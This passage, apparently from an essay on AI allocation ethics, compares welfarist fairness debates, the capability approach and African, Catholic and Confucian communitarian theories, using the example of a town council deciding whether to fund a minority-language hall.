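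Kaplow and Shavell also object that the procedure may never finish when amounts of money can vary continuously, because there may be no next-best option once it has removed the best one. Chang answers that a welfarist ranking could take over after the first round, and that the fair option would still be the starting point.

### Different formulas for different societies

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accept the proof for a single society but think the paper's title overstates the result. Social choice theorists usually define welfarism as ranking welfare levels the same way whatever preferences people have. A rule can depart from this and still respect the Pareto principle if it evaluates each society only by its members' welfare but uses a formula that depends on other facts. Extending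 the theorem to such rules requires further assumptions, including a form of independence.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title, agree with the point but call it irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime wants that principle to affect decisions within a society, not just the choice of that society's welfare formula.

The town's case supports them. If the council multiplies each speaker's welfare by 1.3 because the language is endangered, the hall scores 208,000 and equal cash 202,400, so the hall wins without violating the Pareto principle. But giving all 200,000 euros to the speakers in cash would score 260,000. The weights help the speakers, and they help the language only if the speakers spend the money on it.

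### Is the Pareto principle right?

*Fairness Versus Welfare* (2016) accepts that Kaplow and Shavell's argument is valid but denies that it gives any independent reason to accept welfarism. People who think that a language matters in itself can say that an outcome may be worse overall despite being better for every individual. The theorem still shows that their view has this consequence even if they give the language only a small weight, which they may not have noticed.

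Someone who believes in group welfare could also reply that y is not worse for everyone, because the language community is a beneficiary in its own right and does better in y than in x. Kaplow and Shavell would answer that only individuals count, so the dispute returns to whether a group can have welfare.

The answer also depends on whether "better off" refers to welfare or to preferences. Ana and Ben might both choose y knowing that it will lower their welfare, as parents give up comforts for their children. The Pareto principle would then favour y if applied to their preferences and x if applied to their welfare. Kaplow and Shavell treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, so they would say that the numbers 9 and 10 must leave out how much Ana and Ben care about the language.

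They also allow for what they call tastes for fairness. If people feel better when the law is fair, that feeling is part of their welfare, and so would be residents' pleasure in the language's survival. *Fairness Versus Welfare* objects that this replaces what such people want with something else. A resident who wants the council to value the language for its own sake does not get her wish when the council counts only the pleasure its survival gives her.

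Unanimous preferences can also be mistaken. Suppose the town already has a hall and everyone wants to sell it. The speakers expect the buyer to let them stay, and everyone else expects the buyer to replace it with a swimming pool. At least one group is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the sale is good for them all. People may also have adapted to deprivation and stopped wanting what they lack. So an allocator has good reason not to defer to every unanimous preference in its data. But a welfarist can respond by using better estimates of welfare, and the theorem applies to those estimates too.

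### Ways to limit the conflict

The most cautious design maximises total welfare and uses g only to break ties. It picks x over y and never violates the Pareto principle. But it gives up continuity, since the smallest difference in welfare overrides any difference in g. The language will also almost never affect the choice, because two forecasts of total welfare will rarely be exactly equal. Kaplow and Shavell say they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that only broke literal ties.

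Counting near-ties as ties would give the language more influence but can make the ranking circular. Suppose the system treats welfare totals within 1 point of each other as equal. Option A has a total of 100 and g = 0, B has 99.4 and g = 1, and C has 98.8 and g = 2. B beats A and C beats B because they do more for the language, but A beats C because their totals differ by more than 1 point. The system can avoid this by shortlisting every option within 1 point of the highest total and choosing the one with the highest g. It then picks B when all three are available but C when A is unavailable, which violates independence. It can also leave everyone slightly worse off, though never by more than 1 point in total.

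A welfare floor, under which g counts only if everyone's welfare is above a set level, prevents hardship but not violations of the Pareto principle. With a floor of 8, the allocator still picks y over x. A floor of 9.5 would rule out y, but violations would recur among outcomes in which everyone was above 9.5. The floor also breaks continuity, because g loses all its weight as soon as one person falls below it. Phasing g in above the floor would restore continuity, but by Kaplow and Shavell's theorem the rule would still violate the Pareto principle in some cases.

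Chang mentions another design that first removes every option that is worse for everyone than some other available option, then applies the fairness ranking to the rest. If that ranking included g, the allocator would pick x over y. It would choose the hall if the only alternative were equal cash, but not if unequal cash were possible. This gives the language much more influence than a tie-breaker does, but gives up independence. The council would also need a forecast for each of its 20,000 residents, accurate enough to detect that a speaker would be 1 euro better off with cash than with the hall. Chang expects that in practice somebody will nearly always prefer the fair option, so he suggests using the fairness ranking by itself unless an improvement for everyone is easy to find.

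## What changes when an AI allocates for capabilities?

All the formulas so far need a number for how well off each person is. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Amartya Sen argued that this number should reflect what people are able to do and be, rather than what they own or how satisfied they feel. The capability approach grew out of that argument. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in community life. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning.

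### Why not measure money or satisfaction?

Suppose the council has 1,000 euros to spend on transport for two residents. A trip costs Carla 10 euros. Dan uses a wheelchair and needs an adapted taxi, so a trip costs him 40.

| Use of 1,000 euros | Carla's trips | Dan's trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money (500 euros each) | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Equal capability (200 and 800 euros) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
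| Largest total (all to Carla) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shared accessible bus | 30 | 30 | 60 |

With the same money, Dan can make only a quarter as many trips as Carla. The difference is due to a conversion factor, a fact that determines how much a person can do with a given resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the usual types with a bicycle. A bicycle is of little use to someone who never learned to ride (a personal factor), to a woman whose society forbids women to cycle (a social factor), or to someone in a place without decent roads (an environmental factor).

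The bus changes an environmental factor, and it gives both residents more trips than equal capability does. A system that judged options only by total trips would choose equal money over the bus, because equal money provides 62.5 trips and the bus provides 60. A system that judged options only by equality would have no reason to prefer the bus, with 30 trips each, to equal capability, with 20 each. Sen also did not want equality to override every other concern. He thought that if women live longer than men, that is no reason to reduce women's access to hospitals.

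A utilitarian counts welfare rather than trips, however, and can say that Carla's hundredth trip is worth far less than Dan's first. The Nash product of their trips is 900 for the bus, 625 for equal money and 400 for equal capability, so the familiar rule of maximizing that product already favors the bus. The example is a stronger argument against counting money or trips than against adding up welfare.

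Sen had a separate argument against using satisfaction. If Dan is easy to please and Carla is not, making them equally satisfied could mean giving more to Carla. People living in deprivation often cope by lowering their expectations, which philosophers call having adaptive preferences. Suppose Dan has been housebound for years and rates his life 7 out of 10, while Carla rates hers 5. A system that tried to equalise ratings would help Carla. A system that maximised predicted gains in satisfaction might also help her, if Dan has stopped imagining where he would go.

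A welfarist can correct for this by using a better measure of welfare than ratings. Sen adds that having a choice matters too. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but only the person fasting could have chosen to eat.

### The capability set

In Sen's formal picture, goods matter because of their characteristics. A bicycle, for example, provides transport. Write x for a bundle of goods, c(x) for its characteristics and f for one way of using them. The result, f(c(x)), is a combination of functionings. If X contains all the bundles a person can get, and F all the ways in which that person is able to use them, the capability set is

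Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X, f in F }

A cash grant enlarges X. Cycling lessons enlarge F, and so does a bike lane. Satisfaction does not appear in the formula.

Each member of Q is a whole combination of functionings, so checking functionings one at a time is not enough. The encyclopedia describes a poor single parent who could either take a job that would feed the family or stay at home to look after the children, but not both. A system that checked each functioning separately would record both as available, without recording that the parent has to choose between them.

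It is harder to say how much a capability set is worth. Sen thought a set containing only a person's favourite option was worse than one that also contained others, even if the person would choose the same thing from both. Fayard, Rios Insua and Tsoukiàs, in *A framework for expected capability sets*, assume that adding options never makes a set worse. That doesn't determine how much each option adds, and another brand of washing liquid presumably adds very little. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose using people's own preferences about how diverse their options are.

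### Sen's open list and Nussbaum's ten capabilities

An allocator also needs to know which capabilities to count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She wants governments to guarantee every citizen a minimum level of each. Sen refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list" and leaves the choice to public reasoning, partly to avoid paternalism.

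Nussbaum's version is easier to program, because her minimum levels can serve as constraints. If the minimum were 25 trips each, cash would cost 1,250 euros, which is over budget, but the bus would meet the minimum. Nussbaum holds that the ten capabilities cannot be traded off against one another, but if no option within a council's budget meets every minimum, the council has to leave somebody below one. Her theory also does not cover what justice requires once everyone is above the minimums.

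Sen's version avoids this gap only because it leaves the weights to the community, and he never explained in detail how a community should set them. Researchers have used at least 14 methods to select capabilities, from philosophical argument to surveys, according to a count cited in the encyclopedia. The philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari have used the approach to define what it means for an AI system to benefit someone.

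### The Human Development Index

The best-known measure inspired by the capability approach is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person (on a logarithmic scale), each converted to a score between 0 and 1. Since 2010 the index has been the geometric mean of the three:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

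A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets about 0.62, while one with 0.7 on all three gets 0.70. The ordinary average would be 0.70 for both. Like the Nash product, the geometric mean favours balance, but between dimensions rather than people. If half the population lives to 90 and the other half to 50, the index scores the country the same as if everyone lived to 70. The United Nations publishes a separate version that adjusts for inequality.

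The index does not really measure capabilities, because long life and schooling are mostly functionings and income is a resource. It leaves out political freedom, safety and friendship. An allocator that maximised the index would pay for Dan's trips only if they made him live longer, study more or earn more. The index also lets a gain in income make up for a loss in health, which Nussbaum rejects.

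Most empirical work on capabilities makes a similar compromise, because researchers can observe what people do much more easily than what they could have done. The compromise matters less for poverty, since people rarely choose to be undernourished, than for the language hall, where a resident who never attends may be uninterested or unable to get there.

### Capability measures in machine learning

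Machine learning researchers who study fairness have mostly measured resources. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) separates the measure (what a system distributes) from the rule for distributing it. Giving people equal money and giving them equal trips both follow a rule of equality but use different measures. Lundgard argues that the field has taken its measures for granted, sometimes treating a model's predictive accuracy as a resource to share among groups.

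Lundgard objects to keeping money as the measure and giving disabled people more of it, because extra money does not always get someone past a barrier, such as an employer who refuses to adapt a workplace, and because compensation can imply that disabled people should be pitied. In the transport example, 800 euros buys Dan 20 trips only if a local firm has an adapted taxi.

Defenders of resource measures have a good reply, which is that people should be able to understand and check a measure of justice. Lundgard calls this the publicity criterion. Anyone can check that Carla and Dan each received 500 euros, but to check that they can each make 20 trips, the council has to know about Dan's disability and what he pays for taxis. Carla also has a reason to lie, because if she convinces the system that her trips cost 20 euros each, it will give her 333 euros, enough for 33 trips at their real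 price, and Dan will be able to make fewer than 17.

A more recent paper, *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026), finds that most research on fair allocation still measures fairness by how resources are shared, regardless of people's starting positions. The paper instead studies equality of outcome, using the example of the organisation ARMMAN, which aims to prioritise calls to mothers who engage less so that different demographic groups end up equally engaged. This approach takes account of disadvantage, but it equalises engagement, which is a functioning rather than a capability.

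In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that the people affected by an AI project should decide which capabilities it expands. They object that adding up benefits favours majorities, much as a classifier trained mostly on one group serves that group best. But a sum also counts the size of each gain, so it can favour a minority whose gains are large enough. With 895 speakers, the sum favoured the language hall even though more than 95 percent of residents got nothing from it. Their stronger objection is that a large enough total can hide serious harm to a few people. They therefore count a project as good only if it takes concrete steps to empower every member of the affected community. The hall might pass that test if the community is the speakers, but fail if it is the whole town.

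In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) describe a procedure for auditing AI tools in which auditors ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from a tool, then check how its designers dealt with them. One of their examples is a widely used American health algorithm that used past spending on care to estimate need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because spending reflects need only among people who can get care.

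They also imagine a programme that uses health records to choose diabetic patients for meal deliveries. Its designers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. They might also leave out scanned paper records because these are hard to process, and so exclude patients from poorer areas. *CARE* (2026), a framework for assessing AI tools in reproductive health, adds the tool's design to the list of conversion factors.

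A utilitarian would also object to the health algorithm, because it misidentified who needed care. The audit mainly helps designers know where to look for such errors, and a council could use it whatever theory of value it holds.

### Computing what people are able to do

Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, go further and model the capability set itself. A person chooses among activities, such as running in the park or visiting a museum. Each activity uses up private resources, such as money and time, and may need something shared, such as a road. It also raises or lowers the person's score on several dimensions of welfare. The program maximises all the dimensions at once, within the limits on resources:

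maximise ( F₁(x), …, Fₕ(x) ) subject to Φₗ(x) ≤ Rₗ for every resource l

Here x is the person's plan of activities, each F is a dimension such as health or pleasure, Φₗ(x) is how much of resource l the plan uses, and Rₗ is how much is available. Conversion factors affect both how much of each resource an activity uses and how much good it does the person. The answer is usually a Pareto frontier rather than a single plan. The frontier is the set of outcomes in which no dimension can improve without another getting worse, and Fayard and colleagues use it to approximate the capability set.

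They illustrate it with two invented citizens, Alice, who has a car, and Bob, who does not. Their town may lose either a road or a park. A simple cost-benefit analysis, which adds up effects in money, values the two almost equally. Without the road, Alice would spend an extra 30 minutes on each of her 8 weekly trips, which comes to 3.77 euros a day at 0.11 euros a minute. The park's value, based on the price of a gym pass and the value of the carbon it absorbs, is about 3.75 euros a day. The two losses affect the citizens' frontiers quite differently. Closing the road slightly reduces Alice's options and does not affect Bob, but losing the park removes the healthiest options for both.

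The comparison is a little unfair to cost-benefit analysis, because the price of a gym pass is a crude guess at what a park is worth. A better estimate of Alice's and Bob's welfare might also have favoured the park. The frontier adds information about which options people would lose, and this could help a council design a replacement.

It does not tell the council what to choose. If one frontier lies entirely above another, the higher one is better. Otherwise the council needs another rule, and Fayard and colleagues do not think they have found a satisfactory one. Measuring the area under each frontier, for example, can give the same score to a balanced set of options and a lopsided one. They also worry that a client given a single score will ignore everything else.

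Uncertainty adds a further problem. *A framework for expected capability sets* gives an example with two equally likely futures. In one, a citizen can choose between scores of (2, 7) and (3, 4) on two dimensions of welfare. In the other, the choice is between (4, 3) and (7, 2). Averaging (2, 7) with (7, 2) gives (4.5, 4.5), a balanced life that the citizen cannot have in either future. An allocator that planned with averages would therefore count freedoms that people will never have.

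### Simulations and tests with data

*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) translates Sen's terms into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Capabilities are the actions possible for a simulated person, and functionings are the actions the person takes. Conversion factors become transition probabilities, which determine how likely an attempted action is to work.

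*Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study health care for homeless people in Barcelona. Under current rules, people without a permanent address must register through social services before they can see a primary care doctor, and many do not trust social workers. The simulation put 8 or 16 homeless people and 15 social workers on a small grid and compared the current rules with a proposal to drop the registration requirement. Under the proposal, more of the simulated people stayed healthy, their capability scores were higher and public spending was lower.

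This is weak evidence about Barcelona. The data on individuals were synthetic. Removing an obstacle to seeing a doctor was also almost certain to help, because health fell at every step without care and a hospital admission cost 1,000 euros, compared with 30 for a doctor's visit. The AI only learned how the simulated people would behave and did not allocate anything.

The simulation raises the difficult question of how to count distrust when measuring capabilities. Aguilera and colleagues treat distrust as affecting people's choices, not their capabilities, so someone standing next to a social worker counts as able to get help, even if past trauma makes asking for it very hard. One could equally well call the trauma a personal conversion factor. That would lower the person's capability score and give an allocator a reason to fund trust-building as well as more social workers.

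There is better data on whether AI systems can recognise conversion factors. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for advice from people whose circumstances keep them from using rights they formally have. The requests never state the obstacle outright. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. An AI judge scored 15 language models from 1 to 5 on whether they understood the situation and whether the person could act on their advice.

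All 15 models scored lower for feasible advice than for understanding, by 24 percent on average. The gap was 5 percent for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice. No model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5 for avoiding physical and social harm. The test covers advice rather than budgets, but a language model that allocated services would face a similar task. It might correctly infer that a woman lives six hours from the nearest clinic and still offer her an appointment there.

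### Is a capability ever a collective good?

Fayard and colleagues write that a community's welfare is "not merely the sum" of its citizens' utilities. They model it as a set of frontiers, one for each cluster of similar citizens. This is richer than a sum, but each frontier still describes what individuals can do. Roads, parks and groundwater matter in the model because people use them, and a living river would count as a precondition of people's capabilities.

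Even so, the capability approach can distinguish between outcomes that the welfare formulas treated as ties. When the language of Ana and Ben's town dies out, both lose the option of using it in daily life, even if their welfare stays the same. The descendants of the 800 speakers who gradually switched to the majority language without regret also lose an option, because they can no longer choose to hold a conversation in the old language. The capability approach can therefore count the loss without assigning value to the group itself.

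The size of the loss depends on how much an option that nobody wants is worth. If the option is like an extra brand of washing liquid, the loss is close to nothing. Sen usually describes capabilities as freedoms to live in ways people "have reason to value", and on some readings people can have reason to value things they do not value, though somebody then has to judge what those things are.

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem applies here too. If a continuous score counts options as well as welfare, it will sometimes rank one outcome above another in which everyone has higher welfare. A capability theorist can reply that being better off means having a better capability set. A score that rises whenever everyone's set improves would satisfy the Pareto principle in that sense.

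Several critics, including Gore, find the approach too individualistic and argue that people can hold some capabilities only together. The encyclopedia's examples are friendship, assembly and political speech. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns answers that the critics confuse two claims. The capability approach holds that only individuals are of ultimate moral concern, but not that social life can be explained by looking only at individuals, so it can recognise that capabilities depend on groups. Bondi and colleagues defend the approach similarly, pointing out that group membership and institutions largely determine what power each person has.

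Robeyns's distinction is convincing, but her critics are right that individual capability sets leave something out. Two spouses with small children might each be able to accept a demanding job as long as the other does not. A system that considered them separately would overestimate their freedom, because it would credit both with an option that only one can use. It could also underestimate what the speakers are able to do. If it takes ten volunteers to open the hall, no speaker can open it alone, but they can do it together. An allocator therefore needs to represent what groups can do, even if it values this only for the sake of their members.

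Group self-determination is a harder case for Robeyns. Suppose an AI allocator could predict exactly how the speakers would run the hall, and ran it that way for them. Each speaker would have the same classes and company as if they had run it themselves, but they would not have made the decisions. Robeyns can describe this as a loss to each speaker, because Nussbaum's list includes political participation under control over one's environment. Sen also distinguishes the freedom to pursue one's own well-being from the freedom to pursue other goals one values.

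Defenders of group self-determination would add that the community's claim to govern itself is more than the sum of its members' claims to take part. One reason is that a single vote among 800 almost never changes the result, so the power to decide seems to belong to the speakers together. An individualist can answer that an equal say is valuable to a person even when it doesn't change the outcome. On either view, the council could give the speakers this capability only by handing them the hall's budget and letting them overrule the allocator.

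## What do traditions that put community first ask of an AI allocator?

A capability theorist can treat the speakers' wish to run their own hall as something that matters to each speaker separately. Many African, Catholic and Confucian thinkers would start from the relationships among the speakers instead. They disagree about what follows from those relationships, and several give individuals more protection than their critics expect.

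### Metz's four arguments

In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Thaddeus Metz argues directly against programming AI to maximise utility. He draws on values widespread in sub-Saharan Africa because he thinks any long-standing philosophical tradition probably has some insight to offer, though he is not a relativist. He is arguing against act utilitarianism, the view that a system should do whatever it expects to produce the most welfare each time it acts.

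Metz argues first that people have a dignity that forbids using them merely as a means to a greater good. African thinkers usually trace this dignity to a person's relationships or to vital force, an invisible energy that comes from God. Metz imagines a self-driving car with two critically injured passengers, who will die unless it runs over a pedestrian on the way to the hospital. A car programmed only to minimise deaths would run over the pedestrian. Utilitarians usually reply that such killings do more harm in the long run, for example by destroying trust. Metz considers this reply in the case of a sheriff who frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing two others, and he answers it by supposing that nobody ever finds out. That is harder to suppose about a car, because its program applies to every journey and pedestrians would eventually learn of it. A utilitarian programmer therefore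 has good reason to forbid the manoeuvre, but could not call it wrong if it did maximise welfare.

Metz's argument from group rights draws on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981, which gives rights to peoples as well as to persons. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to mine minerals, and enough foreigners gained, a utilitarian weapons system could side with the enslavers, whereas Metz thinks it should help the people rebel. A utilitarian can reply that slavery would hardly ever maximise welfare, since the foreigners could get the minerals by paying the miners. Individual rights also forbid slavery, so the example does little to show that a people has a good of its own. Metz leaves open whether group rights rest on the rights of individuals.

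Under the principle of "family first", people should help those close to them before strangers, so a household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. Utilitarians can accept much of this, because family members look after one another better when they can rely on each other, and few people would buy a robot that might abandon their mother. The principle is harder to apply to a public allocator. Metz himself calls it patently unjust for officials to use government resources to benefit their own families at the expense of the general welfare. At most, his argument supports putting the council's own residents before the 2,000 speakers in the neighbouring town.

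The last argument concerns self-sacrifice. If a mother would benefit slightly more from some food than her hungry son would, utilitarianism forbids her to give it to him. Metz thinks she may give it to him, and that she may also set a care robot to rescue her sick child before rescuing her in a fire. A utilitarian who counts satisfied desires can answer that the mother's desire for her son to eat belongs in the calculation. But even then, the total benefit could still be slightly greater if she kept the food. Suppose all the other residents of the town offer to give up their 10 euros so that the speakers can have a hall. Equal cash payments would still produce 40,000 euros more in benefits than the hall, so an allocator that maximised the sum would have to refuse the offer unless giving was worth about 2 euros to each of those residents. This is the hardest of the four cases for a utilitarian,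 because nobody can complain when people give away their own share.

Each of the four arguments either rules out certain actions by an AI system or permits people to choose less than the maximum, but none determines how the council should divide a million euros.

### Gyekye and the needs that everyone shares

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye offers a positive aim, the common good, which he defines as what every member of a community needs to function in a human society. Woodard reports in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory* that Gyekye insists the common good is "not a surrogate for the sum of the different individual ...".

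Suppose connecting the town's last 100 residents to clean water would be worth 1,000 euros to each of them, and a firework display would be worth 6 euros to each of the 20,000 residents. The display has the larger total value, 120,000 euros against 100,000. Gyekye's theory favours the water because water, unlike fireworks, is something everyone needs.

The theory still concerns the well-being of individuals, and Woodard classes it as welfarist. Unlike a simple sum, it counts only shared needs, and individual rights limit what may be done to meet them. A programmer could write it much like Nussbaum's minimum levels, with a list of needs and a set of forbidden actions. Deciding which needs belong on the list would be the difficult part.

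Metz thinks the theory leaves out wrongs in how people treat one another. He thinks there is something wrong with getting rich from selfish motives, tolerating great inequality or failing to greet people, even if everyone's needs are met. He therefore bases his own theory on relationships.

### Metz and the capacity for relationships

Metz defines a communal relationship as one that combines identity and solidarity. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we", enjoy belonging together, and coordinate their activities for one another's sake. They show solidarity when they try to understand one another, sympathise, and act out of compassion to improve one another's lives.

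Metz's theory places the highest value on each person's capacity for communal relationships, rather than on the relationships themselves. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, Segun contrasts this with another African view, that people should seek communal relationships in order to become fully human. Segun prefers Metz's version, partly because it provides a basis for individual rights.

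Metz holds that people must honour people's capacity for friendship, which means treating those who have it with respect, and not promote it, which would mean bringing about as much of it as possible. Suppose an allocator could spread a false rumour about a newcomer, who would lose 10 friendships, while the residents who united against him would form 60 new ones. An allocator that promoted friendship would spread the rumour because the town would gain 50 friendships overall, but one that honoured people's capacity for friendship would not, because lying about the newcomer would be disrespectful to him.

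Changing what the system counts does not solve the problem. A system that minimised the number of people isolated by anyone would isolate one person to stop a gang from isolating five. Honouring forbids this too, because each agent has a duty not to isolate people, even to prevent others from doing so. A programmer could come closer by having the system discard every option in which the system itself wrongs someone. But this filter does not give the system a quantity to maximise, so it needs another rule for choosing among the remaining options. Metz also thinks people have strong reason to form communal relationships and help others form them, and the filter does not determine how much of its budget the council should spend on this.

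Solidarity also requires compassion, and Metz thinks one can regard AI systems as mere tools of their designers. If so, an AI system could fund the hall, but only the people who built the system or voted for the budget could show the speakers solidarity.

### Objections from Woodard and Flikschuh

The first of Woodard's three questions about Metz's relational theory is why the capacity to act should make someone's interests more important. The theory gives full moral status to beings that can both offer and receive identity and solidarity, and lower status to those that can only receive them. Woodard imagines Agent, who has the capacity to act by nature but never gets to use it, and Patient, who lacks it. Both would benefit equally from some help, but only one can have it. The theory implies that Agent should get the help, and Woodard cannot see why.

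He also asks why the capacity for relationships would be valuable if not for the relationships it makes possible, and why its value should give people a reason to use it in some ways and not others. Two people could use it to keep up a relationship that makes them both miserable. Metz wants to avoid deriving duties from the value of relationships, so he can't simply object that this one is bad. The second question matters for an allocator, which has to distinguish a supportive club from an abusive one before it funds either.

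Woodard suggests using Metz's account of relationships in a different theory, collective consequentialism, which judges what people do together by its results. On this view, people have reason to take part in practices that sustain friendly relationships because those relationships are a powerful cause of well-being. Greeting a neighbour, for example, is part of a practice of showing respect, which is justified because it makes lives go better. Metz objects that such theories give the wrong explanation of why greeting matters and that nothing like them appears in African philosophy. Woodard replies that Gyekye, in describing the ethics of the Akan people of West Africa, often calls patterns of behaviour good because of their consequences for human well-being.

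This version is easier to turn into an objective. Suppose the council funds one meeting place a year for ten years, each for a different group, and each is worth 40,000 euros less than equal cash, as the language hall is. The total shortfall is then 400,000 euros. If the whole practice makes residents more willing to help one another, and each of the 20,000 residents values this at 25 euros over the decade, the gain is 500,000 euros and the practice is worth having. An ordinary utilitarian system could reach the same answer if it planned all ten years together. The collective theory makes more difference to the residents than to the system, because each resident has to decide whether to do their part.

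Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, challenges the foundations of Metz's theory. Metz denies that moral conclusions can follow from claims about what exists, yet he derives people's moral status from a capacity they have, which Flikschuh considers moral metaphysics. She asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics, and argues that philosophers should be as open to African accounts of what exists as to Western ones. Metz could answer that "this capacity gives people dignity" is itself a moral claim, so he has not derived values from facts alone, but others could defend vital force in the same way.

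The dispute affects whose interests an allocator has to consider. *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory* describes African moral life as deeply connected with beliefs about the afterlife and supernatural powers, which Metz leaves out of his theory. If ancestors remain members of a community, as many African traditions hold, the loss of its language may matter to them as well as to its living speakers.

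### Catholic social teaching

The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), calls for AI to serve the common good, which it defines as the "sum total of social conditions" that help groups and individuals reach fulfilment. The sum is of conditions, such as peace or a fair legal system, rather than of benefits. The note rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment mainly by economic measures or efficiency, because optimising resources must not penalise the most fragile. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), adds that the common good is a "plus" that arises when people's efforts affect one another and that cannot be explained by adding up individual goods.

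The "plus" could mean only that people benefit more when others join in, as when 95 newcomers made the hall more valuable to everyone who used it. In that case, a correct sum already includes it. It might instead be a good of the community itself. *Clarifying the common good* distinguishes three views of such a good by imagining three soldiers who risk their lives for their country. Tom wants to save a larger number of fellow citizens. Fred thinks that neither he nor his family can live well under an unjust government. Joe considers his country's good higher than that of its members, and would die for it even if hardly any of them survived the war. The article argues that Fred's view is the most Christian, because Tom treats relationships as mere means and Joe values an abstract idea apart from the people who make up the country. For Fred, a good community is part of what makes its members'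 lives good, so a welfarist with a broad enough account of welfare could accept much of this view.

Catholic teaching differs more clearly from welfarism on who should act. Under its principle of subsidiarity, higher authorities should not take over what families, associations and local communities can do for themselves. Leo XIV applies this principle to technology companies as well as states, and warns against letting an algorithm select who is worthy when nobody bears responsibility for the judgement. A council that followed this teaching would give the speakers' association a budget before trying to calculate the best timetable for their hall. It would also make sure residents could challenge the system's decisions.

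### Confucian harmony

Calcott and Earp observe in *Relational moral philosophy needs relational moral psychology* that people most strongly associate the idea that morality is about relationships with Confucius. The classical texts describe a good community as harmonious, and they distinguish harmony from sameness. In the *Zuo Tradition*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup. The cook balances different ingredients and adds whatever is lacking, whereas nobody would want to eat water seasoned with water. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, the exemplary person seeks harmony without conformity, and the petty person does the reverse. Another passage advises rulers to worry more about dividing what they have unevenly than about having little.

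The soup analogy is an argument against an allocator valuing goods separately and adding up the results. In a weighted sum, another spoonful of salt always raises the score, but in a soup its value depends on what is already in the pot, and too much ruins the meal. A council could model this with a formula in which the value of one part of town life depends on the others. The hall would then be worth more in a town with few meeting places than in one with fifty. The texts do not contain such a formula, however. In them, a cultivated person who knows the people involved judges the balance, and an AI system would need either that judgement or someone who has it to correct its results.

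### Dissenters inside the group

Suppose the speakers' association takes over the hall and bars 40 of the 800 speakers because they married outsiders. The other 760 may feel closer to one another. An AI allocator could make such pressure to conform more effective, for instance by identifying families that have begun to use the majority language at home and directing benefits to the others.

Oyowe (2013), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argues against Metz that a theory that makes communal harmony the most basic value cannot provide a secure basis for individual freedom and rights. Calcott and Earp call it a stereotype that African moral thought submerges the individual in the group, but a particular AI system could still pose that risk.

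Gyekye can reply that individual rights limit what a community may do for the common good. Those limits would stop the council from punishing families for the language they speak. It is less clear that they would help the 40, because the other speakers can claim a right to choose whom they associate with.

Metz can reply that his basic value is a capacity that each of the 40 has, and that shutting them out fails to honour it. This is a good answer to the charge that he puts harmony first. Yet Woodard reports that Metz also wants his theory to explain why it is wrong, other things being equal, to ignore local customs or to remain single and childless. Other reasons can outweigh these judgments, but the judgments still count against someone who wants to live differently. Metz also includes the belief that leaders should seek consensus rather than settle political conflicts while people still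 disagree. That protects a minority that can hold out, but it gives everyone else a reason to press the minority to agree.

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) discuss ubuntu, an African ideal that ties each person's humanity to the humanity of others, in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*. They accept that respect for individual autonomy may conflict with communal decision-making, and look for common ground in the idea that a community can help its members choose freely how to live. That idea describes supportive communities well, but it offers less to people who need protection from their own community.

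Leo XIV gives persons priority, writing that communal ideologies are worthless unless they lead to the flourishing of individual men and women. He condemns the uniformity of the Tower of Babel, where everyone spoke a single language, and insists that laws and jobs must reflect women's equal dignity. Critics can point to the Church's own record, and he acknowledges that journalists were crucial in exposing abuses within the Church. He also treats some moral truths as non-negotiable, so dissenters can expect respect as persons but can't expect every disagreement to be treated as open.

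Confucians can answer that Yan Ying warned against silencing critics. He told his ruler that a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler favours, and that a courtier who only agrees contributes nothing. But the critic he described is a senior official. A barred speaker with no position in the association would need a right to be heard, which Yan Ying's comparison of harmony to soup does not establish.

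### Where the theories disagree about the hall

Each theory makes the choice between the hall and equal cash depend on a different question.

| Theory | What the council has to ask |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Do the hall's benefits exceed 200,000 euros? |
| Gyekye | Does everyone need a place to take part in their own culture? |
| Metz | Which choice respects each resident's capacity for communal relationships? |
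| Woodard's alternative | Would a general practice of funding such places make lives go better? |
| Leo XIV | Has the council looked after the most vulnerable, and can the speakers run the hall? |
| Confucian harmony | Does the hall improve the balance of the town's life as a whole? |

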